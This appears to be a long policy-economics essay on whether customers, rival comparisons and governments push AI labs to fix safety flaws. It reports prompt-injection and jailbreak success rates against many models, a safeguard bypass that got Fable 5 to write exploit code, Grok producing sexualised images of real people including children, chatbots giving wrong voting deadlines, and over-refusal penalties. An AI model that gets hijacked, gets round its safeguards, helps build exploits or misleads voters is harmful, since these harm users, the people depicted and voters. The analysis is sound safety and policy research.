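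Federal staff then hardly used Grok. For *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026), Reuters reviewed the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses and found more than 400 that named a supplier. OpenAI's models, including those inside Microsoft's products, accounted for 234, Google for 33, Anthropic for 26 and xAI for three. Agencies could buy Grok through the GSA only from late September, which explains part of the gap. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon, which later allowed Grok on its classified networks.

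The people Reuters interviewed mostly didn't blame the antisemitic posts for Grok's low usage. A Pentagon source said engineers preferred Claude and Gemini partly because Grok is "just not the best model out there". The Department of Veterans Affairs turned down a Grok-based product because the chatbot did not meet its requirements, according to another source, who did not give details. The head of one business software company, however, saw the low usage as a sign of weak security. Grok also lost ground among corporate users. Netskope, which monitors its clients' web traffic, found that the share of users on Grok had fallen from a peak of five in every thousand to two. Even at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February 2026, some engineers were slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind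 in Coding* (2026).

The government did drop one lab during this period, but for restricting how its models could be used rather than for a safety flaw. According to the Help Net Security piece, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon ended the relationship the next day and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A lab that wanted to keep this customer would have learned that limiting how the government may use a model puts the relationship at greater risk than antisemitic posts do.

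### Consumers and Grok's images

From late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, found that Grok would alter photographs of real people, including children, to make them look almost naked. xAI had deliberately offered a "Spicy" mode, so not all of the sexual content was an unintended flaw. But in January xAI added blocks on sexualised images of real people, and these did not fully work. Reuters found in early February that the Grok chatbot still made such images on request.

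Grok gained users during the backlash over sexualized images. The research firm Apptopia put its share of the US chatbot market at 14% in December and 17.8% in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which counts daily app users, gives lower figures but a similar rise, from 12% to 15.2%. In January, Grok also entered the ten most downloaded apps on Apple's store for the first time, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*.

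App data may overstate Grok's popularity. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found in a February survey that 8% of US adults used Grok at all, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini. An overstatement would not affect the comparison between December and January, because Apptopia measured both months the same way.

Grok's downloads fell after X limited some of the chatbot's functions to paying users. Social Media Today, citing the Wall Street Journal and the data firm AppMagic, reports a drop from a peak of more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. On the most troubling reading, the flaw was attracting customers and the restriction drove them away. In the decision rule, *m* would then be negative, because the lab would lose customers by fixing the flaw and gain them by leaving it alone.

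The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits others. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer thought X's promotion of Grok was the main reason for its growth. Downloads also tend to fall after any burst of publicity, and charging for features would have reduced them even if nobody had made an improper image. The figures do rule out a visible exodus of disgusted users at the height of the scandal.

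The distinction between customers and strangers would predict this, since the users who asked for the pictures got what they wanted and the people pictured had no subscription to cancel. Those people did have lawyers and regulators. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that over $500 million was reserved for possible litigation losses. Meanwhile, revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026). Nearly all the visible pressure came through *g*, the rule's term for the expected cost from courts and governments.

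Advertisers on X are also customers, and they are more sensitive to embarrassment than users are. Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the same quarter. SpaceX attributed the drop to a temporary effect of overhauling its advertising tools, but it had an obvious interest in that explanation. Because the drop came just after the images spread, it is the only sign in the Grok accounts that customers may have left over the flaw.

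Consumers can move when they want to. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon made it popular with the administration's critics, and that usage jumped, briefly taking Claude to the top of Apple's US app store. Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that the share of US adults using Claude weekly rose from 3.0% to 4.3% during March and April 2026. Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise, but the result was barely significant and could be due to chance, since several services were tested.

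In that case, people switched because of what a company stood for in a political dispute that dominated the news. A jailbreak that lets someone write attack code gives ordinary users no comparable reason to switch.

### Revenue after the summer of 2026

The labs' accounts for the second half of 2026 are a natural place to look for signs that business customers punish flaws on a large scale. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes how OpenAI's models broke into outside computer systems in July.

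*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second. The percentages exaggerate the slowdown because the company had become much bigger. In dollars, revenue grew by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Anthropic told investors that lower prices and discounts had taken about $600 million off its growth between the two quarters. That is more than 40% of the $1.4 billion difference, so safety concerns could explain at most the rest.

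Another part of the explanation is probably a shortage of computers. "We have consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", Anthropic wrote in the filing, as quoted in ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The shortage weakens the threat of leaving in a way that did not arise in the software studies. A software vendor can sell any number of copies of a program, so it loses a sale whenever a customer leaves. But a lab that cannot serve everyone who wants its model can give a departing customer's capacity to someone who is waiting. While the shortage lasts, the lab loses little revenue unless so many customers leave that nobody is waiting.

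The customer figures support the same conclusion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of customers that spent $1 million in one year was spending about $9 million in the next. A figure that high could hide many departures, since one company that increases its spending twentyfold makes up for several that leave.

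OpenAI's revenue allows a rough comparison between a safety failure and a disappointing product. It grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third, when the July break-ins happened. Growth then stopped. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that annualised revenue, a projection of a full year's sales from recent business, was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. People familiar with the company's finances told the Wall Street Journal that the main cause was the weak reception of GPT-6.2, its newest model. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) had already pointed to a price war with Chinese competitors in August.

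None of these accounts attributes a loss of revenue to a safety flaw. Flaws may still cost the labs money, because contracts take months to expire and small losses don't show up in total revenue. One per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $170 million, which nobody could pick out in a quarter of 47% growth, yet it is several times the cost of every fix in the invented example. A large lab might therefore have good reason to fix a flaw even if outsiders could not see any customers leaving. But its losses from a late release also grow with its sales, so size alone doesn't determine whether a fix is worth a delay.

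### Whether rivals gain or lose

One firm's failure also affects its competitors, an effect called a spillover. Rivals gain customers if buyers blame only the firm that failed, but lose them if buyers see the failure as a warning about all products of that kind.

After a flaw, rivals can gain customers from the lab that failed and lose some of their own to distrust of AI. Which effect is larger depends on the firms' sizes. Suppose a lab with 40% of the market loses a tenth of its customers after a flaw, and three quarters of those go to rivals while the rest give up on AI. The rivals gain 3% of the market. But they have 60% of it, so if one in twenty of their own customers also gives up on AI, the gain disappears. The larger the rivals are compared with the lab that failed, the smaller the share of their own customers they can lose before they are worse off.

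Distinguishing these cases requires total sales as well as market shares. After the 1982 poisonings, Tylenol lost roughly 30 percentage points of market share, and the other brands, which had held about 65%, must have gained those points. If people bought as many painkillers as before, the rivals' sales rose by nearly half. If enough frightened buyers stopped taking painkillers, rivals could have had a bigger share of a smaller market and sold less. In software, a disclosed flaw lowered a vendor's share price more in competitive markets, which suggests that investors expected rivals to pick up the customers.

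There is some evidence that attitudes toward one AI company spread to the whole industry, but little that customers' behaviour does. Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, argues that most people treat AI as a single category, so they blame "AI" for what one company's model did. He reports that only about 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how the technology develops. His opinion piece doesn't name the surveys behind its figures, and low trust in an industry doesn't show that one company's failure caused it. Trent notes that use has kept growing while trust has fallen. Apptopia's data also show growing use, with the market for chatbot apps up 152% in the year to January 2026, the month of the Grok images.

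If he is right about blame, a lab has less to fear from its own flaws. A customer who thinks all models are equally unsafe gains nothing by changing supplier, so *m* falls, and competitors bear part of the damage, which the lab doesn't count. They then have a reason to want the flaw fixed, even though they would also like to win the lab's customers.

Trent also cites research in which most consumers held the business they were dealing with and the developer of the model jointly responsible when an AI service went wrong. An airline whose chatbot misleads passengers would share the blame with the lab that built the model. That gives the airline a reason to care about flaws that hurt its own passengers, though not about a jailbreak that helps a stranger attack a hospital. The airline can also compare suppliers and decide whether to switch.

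Such buyers seem to have grown more trusting while the public grew less so. Wang and colleagues found that executives' trust in the leading labs had risen, with about 80% of companies comfortable using models directly from a lab, up from about 40% in March 2024. The survey came out in January 2026, after Grok's antisemitic posts but before that summer's incidents, so it can't show whether those incidents reduced executives' trust.

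## Comparisons of models by testers, journalists and rival labs

A customer has little reason to leave a lab over a flaw if she can't tell whether its rivals are safer. In a side-by-side comparison, testers put the same questions or attacks to several models and publish the results together, so she can see how much safer another lab's model would be.

Comparisons can also make a fix worth more. Suppose two labs' models each follow planted instructions in 30% of tests, and one lab cuts its rate to 10%. Without a comparison, customers have only the lab's word for the improvement. If somebody repeats the test every few months, the next results will include the 20-point gap, and the lab can use it to win customers from the other. That raises *m* in the decision rule even though both labs started with the same flaw. Repeated testing also makes a narrow block less attractive, because testers can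 come back with attacks the lab hasn't seen.

The effect of these comparisons depends on labs caring about the results. Few customers have visibly left a lab over a flaw, so it is more useful to look at what labs did after being compared.

### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots real voters' questions on behalf of Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the chatbots' October answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

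Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked about one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were too late. Such results ought to hurt a lab, because anyone can understand a wrong deadline and a voter can switch chatbots in a minute.

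An Anthropic spokesman questioned the method, saying the researchers had worked partly through the API, the interface developers use to connect their software to a model, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar. Meta raised a similar objection in 2024. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* described a test in which Meta's Llama 2 model told Californians they could vote by text message. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because Llama 2 was meant for developers, and said its public assistant mostly sent people to official sources. The objection can be fair, but a lab can raise it against almost any large test, since researchers use the API to send questions in bulk.

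Microsoft didn't dispute the figures in its statement. It said it had improved Copilot's election answers and was still testing them. It gave no details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem remains.

In its reply to NPR, Anthropic mentioned no change to Claude. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published six months before the test, set out plans that included a banner directing users to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works, as Tech Policy Press explains. OpenAI built data from the same nonprofit into ChatGPT's answers, a feature that was live by 20 October according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Official data can replace a wrong deadline in an answer, while a banner leaves it on the screen. That may be part of the reason ChatGPT did better, but both labs had made their choices before the results came out.

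Better evidence would come from testing the same chatbots twice. States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, did so with Google's AI search answers and ChatGPT. In autumn 2025 it collected 497 responses and found errors in 6.9% of Google's and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In a later round, it found none. States United's *AI and Elections* doesn't establish why, but it records that around February 2026 Google began replacing some written answers with lists of links, especially on elections. Like a stricter classifier, this change reduces errors partly by withholding answers, which voters then have to find themselves.

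Rankings also vary from test to test, which makes a bad ranking easier to dismiss. When the startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, Grok did worst on elections, making errors in nearly 52% of its answers, compared with 36% for the group. Only Anthropic commented, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. ChatGPT, which did fairly well in the American voting test, did badly in one by the think tank Demos during Scotland's 2026 election. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* gives ChatGPT's error rate in that test as 46.2%, compared with 34.1% across five services.

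In some comparisons, nearly every model fails. NPR reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but after two or three prompts, all except Gemini listed candidates who matched the user's politics. Google could benefit from that result, while the other four companies shared the embarrassment.

### Attack scores in system cards

Models are easier to compare on prompt injection than on election answers because testers can run the same attacks on every model. Labs usually release each major model with a system card, a document describing how the model did in safety tests. Some cards now include rivals' scores.

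The most prominent of these scores come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions for attackers. In one, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and each model was vulnerable to some of them, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). The fuller paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, so those three labs would find it hard to dismiss the method.

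Gray Swan then built a standard test from attacks that had worked on several models. It measures the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 tries. In July 2026, attackers given 15 tries hijacked Anthropic's Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. They hijacked Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another lab, in 16.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduced the figures, so the comparison reached security staff who might act on it.

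By September the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, for a total of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model failed in 1.0% of cases within 15 tries. Opus 5 failed in 4.8%, more than twice its July rate. The best model from another lab, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed in 9.2%, and most of the others in between 24% and 53%. The best outside model failed about twice as often as Opus 5 in September, compared with eight times as often in July. The narrower gap could mean that rivals were catching up, but the attacks and the models in the table had both changed.

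Gray Swan also tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but tested other labs' models through their public services, which may include such protections. This would tend to understate Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic decided which results to publish, and its September card omits models that attackers had targeted in recent competitions, because their scores would have looked unfairly bad.

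Ten days after the Opus 5 card appeared, OpenAI added prompt-injection results to its card for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in web pages, files and similar sources succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time on average. That is lower than Gray Swan's 20.0%, but it is the rate for a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 44% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI used different attacks, so neither number can be converted into the other.

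Anthropic's chart can't have caused OpenAI's reported improvement, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker called GPT-Red before releasing the model. One technique that had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time against Sol. The chart may have prompted OpenAI to publish its results, though the timing is the only evidence for that.

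Labs can also avoid comparison with rivals. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI highlighted gains over its own GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers learn from this that OpenAI's product is getting safer, but not whether a competitor's is safer.

### Safety grades

Other organisations grade the labs rather than individual models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The grades follow the American university scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F. The index also lists the grades from its previous edition.

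| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated the risk management of several labs in July 2025. It gave none more than 35%, and ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

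These grades are weak evidence of how a lab responds to any particular flaw. If the panel gave equal weight to all six areas, and to the nine indicators under "current harms", raising one of those indicators from F to A would add about 0.07 points (4 ÷ 54) to a company's score. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points. The panellists set their own weights, so this estimate is rough, but repairing a jailbreak would probably leave a lab's letter grade unchanged.

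Grades might still push labs toward better general practice. The best possible example is Meta, which published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also updated their frameworks, and the institute notes that American and European legal deadlines were approaching. The law is a more likely cause of these updates than the grades, since it applied to all five companies at about the same time and xAI's grade fell despite its update.

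Other changes went against the panel's advice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which also reported the ranking, found that its top four labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Anthropic kept its first place and its C+ after weakening its promise. A ranking can't penalise a retreat that all the leaders make together, and here the absolute grades hardly did either.

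### Labs that test or criticise each other

Competitors have the skill to find each other's flaws and a motive to publish them. The best-known precedent in software is Google's Project Zero, one of the programmes behind the browser data. Since 2014 it has looked for flaws in products from companies such as Microsoft and Apple, and it normally publishes them after 90 days, even if they haven't been patched.

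In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft publicly complained that its customers would suffer. Google kept its disclosure deadline but soon added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch on the way. By Project Zero's own count, vendors' average time to fix a reported flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Patching was probably getting faster for other reasons too, but the deadline removes a vendor's easiest option, which is to delay a fix while nobody else knows about the flaw. Google's own products face the same deadline, so competitors can't easily dismiss it as an attack on them.

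In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on 27 August. Neither lab came out ahead overall. *Key Findings from Anthropic × OpenAI Joint Safety Evaluation*, a summary of OpenAI's half, reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better than Claude, which was weak against requests in the past tense, though scoring mistakes affected the comparison. Claude was as good as o3 or slightly better at keeping passwords in its instructions secret. On factual questions without web access, Claude often declined to answer, so it gave fewer wrong answers than OpenAI's models but also fewer right ones. In its own half, Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude or o3 to help with simulated misuse.

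The exercise did both labs little commercial harm. Each had agreed to it, each did better on some tests, and the results came out after OpenAI had released a newer model. OpenAI introduced them by noting that GPT-5, launched three weeks earlier, showed "substantial improvements" in several areas, including resistance to misuse. The improvements may owe something to Anthropic's tests, but OpenAI credited its work on reasoning models, and three weeks is a short time to retrain a model. Under Project Zero's rules, by contrast, the vendor doesn't choose the tester or the publication date.

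Competition also restricts this kind of testing. In early August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using its coding tool, but promised to keep access open for safety tests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that labs should test each other's models because each lab has blind spots, but that fear of antitrust action may deter them even when it is unfounded. Anthropic had already asked American regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. A developer can also test another's model without this kind of cooperation, as Amazon did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026.

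Researchers can criticize a rival lab publicly without special access or legal help. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the launch reckless and said other labs at least tested their models and documented the results. However, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late.

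xAI published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The criticism may have helped, but xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers on 31 July, and EU rules for such models took effect two days later. The change was mostly on paper. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. It also found that nothing in the company's procedures connected a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Grok's users, meanwhile, had no obvious reason to care whether a card existed.

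### What comparisons reward

If customers and journalists notice only the worst performer, a lab need only avoid last place. ChatGPT's error rate of one in ten on voting questions would look poor by itself, but it looks respectable next to Claude's one in three. Prompt-injection scores suggest that some labs aim higher. Anthropic already had the best published results in November 2025. On the July 2026 version of Gray Swan's test, its failure rate within 15 tries still fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and on the September version it fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. A lab that cared only about avoiding last place could have stopped much earlier. Rivalry needn't be the reason, since a hijacked agent harms Anthropic's paying customers. xAI finished near the bottom of the safety index and has shown no sign of concern. Comparison seems to motivate labs that sell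 reliability to businesses more than it motivates other labs.

Labs may also put their effort into whatever the testers measure. Anthropic's September card reports an election test with 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. With no extra instructions, the model handled 99.67% of the harmful requests safely and refused none of the harmless ones. That test covers attempts to misuse Claude, such as writing deceptive messages to voters, but doesn't measure whether Claude gets a registration deadline right. A month later, outsiders found that it got the deadline wrong a third of the time.

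The choice of test can change which model looks safe. The networking company Cisco tried to jailbreak 15 models with single requests and over longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did almost equally well against single requests, failing 2.19% and 2.74% of the time. Over longer conversations, they failed 11.16% and 24.68% of the time. A lab that tuned its model only for single requests could advertise a score that is a poor guide to how the model handles longer attacks.

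Improving one score can also worsen another. When Fable 5.1's classifiers detect a risky cybersecurity request, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In one coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and attackers hijacked it in 9.77% of those. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself ended in a hijacking. The safeguard against misuse had made the product easier to hijack, which a comparison of jailbreaks alone would not have shown.

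Testers can limit the problem by changing the test. Gray Swan holds new competitions and updates its attacks, and Opus 5's rise from 2.0% to 4.8% suggests how much safer an older set can make a model look. Gray Swan has also trained a stronger automated attacker for coding tasks. With up to 200 tries at each scenario, it succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 against Fable 5.1. Anthropic plans to use this attacker as its main coding test, but its card gives the attacker's results only for Claude models, so customers still can't see how other labs' models would do on the hardest test.

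Comparisons of usefulness can have the opposite effect, by penalising a lab for its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a testing company, Vals AI, counted the model's refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on a set of graduate-level science questions. Its overall score barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the drop was confined to subjects that its classifiers monitor closely. But a biology company choosing a model would look at those subjects, so such a ranking raises *c* in the decision rule. Anthropic has since reduced the blocking. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says that the safeguards are just as robust. If so, customers lost nothing by the change, but the published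 figures measure only the reduction in blocking, and the evidence for robustness is Anthropic's own statement.

The lab that publishes the most about its safety flaws can look the worst. Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared what three labs disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic gave attack success rates for each kind of product, from 0% to 78.6%, and showed how they rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores, and Google only relative improvements, so a journalist looking for an alarming number could find one only in Anthropic's disclosures. VentureBeat later led a story with the 31% rate at which attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent before its safeguards engaged. The Decoder reported in a headline that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted prompt injections better than its rivals but still fell to strong attacks "alarmingly often". Rivals in the same test failed as much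 as 92% of the time.

Journalists and graders can offset this by counting silence against a lab. Both VentureBeat articles included tables of what each company had withheld, and the Future of Life Institute grades labs on information sharing, giving Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B- each, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D- each. An outside tester such as Gray Swan relies less on disclosure, because it can attack every lab's public model whether or not the lab publishes anything. But it can't switch off a lab's safeguards to see how the bare model behaves. On tests without safeguards, a lab that publishes a bad result still looks worse than one that keeps it private.

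## When rival models have the same flaw

A comparison gives customers a reason to switch only if the models differ. In Gray Swan's competition, attackers got past the defences of all 13 leading models at least some of the time, so any of those labs could have pointed out that its rivals were vulnerable too. It is tempting to conclude from this dilution of blame that nobody will bother to fix a shared flaw. That conclusion needs three premises:

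1. Customers, journalists and officials judge a lab against its rivals, and have no fixed standard of their own.
2. The rivals' models have the same flaw, and people know it.
3. No rival will fix the flaw soon, or nobody would notice if one did.

If any of these is false, a shared flaw can cost a lab as much as a flaw of its own.

### A market-share example

Suppose each lab's market share equals its model's quality divided by the total quality of all models on sale. Jo's model of browsers used the same rule for users who were willing to switch. Suppose also that four labs sell models of quality 1, and that a flaw halves the quality of any model that has it.

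| Situation | Quality of lab A's model | Quality of each rival's model | Lab A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model has the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Only A's model has it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 ÷ 3.5 = 14% |
| All four models have it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25% |
| All four had it, and A has fixed it | 1 | 0.5 | 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40% |

A loses 11 points of market share when it alone has the flaw, and none when all four labs have it. This supports the argument that a shared flaw dilutes blame. But A gains 15 points by fixing the shared flaw first, compared with 11 for fixing a flaw only it has. As soon as A does so, the other three drop to 20% each and bear the blame they had escaped. The next lab to fix the flaw rises from 20% to 33%, and even the last gains 11 points.

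The *m* in the decision rule included only customers a lab would otherwise lose. Customers won from rivals belong on the same side of the rule. When rivals share the flaw, customers won from them are the entire gain until a rival acts.

The lab in the first section's invented example earns $400 million a quarter. If it has 25% of the market, the whole market is worth $1.6 billion a quarter, and a lead of 15 points would bring in about $18 million a week. If customers moved at once, a two-week head start would more than cover the $24 million cost of the fix and the ordinary delay. Software vendors seem to have responded to a similar incentive, since they patched shared flaws sooner when a direct rival had them too.

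The result depends heavily on the assumption that customers think the flaw halves the product's quality. That might be nearly true of a prompt injection that leaks the customer's own files, but probably not of a jailbreak that helps a stranger attack a hospital. If customers think such a jailbreak makes a model 2% worse, the first lab to fix it raises its market share from 25% to 25.4%, which is worth $6 million a quarter. If they don't mind the flaw at all, and the stricter safety classifier makes the model 3% less useful to them, the lab's share falls to 24.4% and it loses $9 million a quarter. For jailbreaks, then, the first lab to act may lose revenue by adding a safeguard its customers dislike, and market pressure alone gives it little reason to go first.

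### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a lab defending itself by pointing out that rivals had the same flaw. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

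Anthropic expected people to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. According to the company's 12 June statement, reproduced in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

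On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials in the Trump administration. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon described how its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The government talked to Anthropic for hours on Friday but couldn't persuade it to withdraw the model. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls on both models.

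The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check anyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. By about ten that evening, customers had lost a model that had been on sale for three days. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

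On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

### What the rivals' models could do

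Anthropic argued from the start that the flaw was not unusual. In its statement of 12 June, it said the software weaknesses Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by the leading labs.

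Anthropic then tested the claim. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several weaknesses in software and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that three less capable models could identify the same weaknesses: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

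These tests come from the accused company and concern a report that the public hasn't seen. The tests have limited outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who got the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She thought the researchers had asked the questions that defenders ordinarily ask.

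Officials could accept the tests and still reject the conclusion. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as threats to national security because they fell below the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government. Anthropic was measuring what one technique had given an attacker, while the official was concerned with what the model could do without its safeguards. If someone can get past the safeguards to reach a harmless ability, an official may fear that the next attempt will reach a dangerous one. Anthropic says the technique reached only the probably harmless requests in its classifiers' safety margin, and nobody has published evidence that it reached further. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but the basis for the suspicion was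 unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

Sharing the flaw with its rivals therefore did not protect Anthropic, because the government applied a threshold that only Anthropic exceeded instead of comparing the labs. In the decision rule, dilution lowers *m*, which depends on customers, but it lowers *g*, the expected cost from governments and courts, only if officials also compare labs. As rivals grow more capable, they can cross the threshold too. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

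### Whether Anthropic refused a fix

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the harshest account of Anthropic's conduct. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the order would not have come if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

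People close to Anthropic described events differently, saying the government called at one o'clock on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

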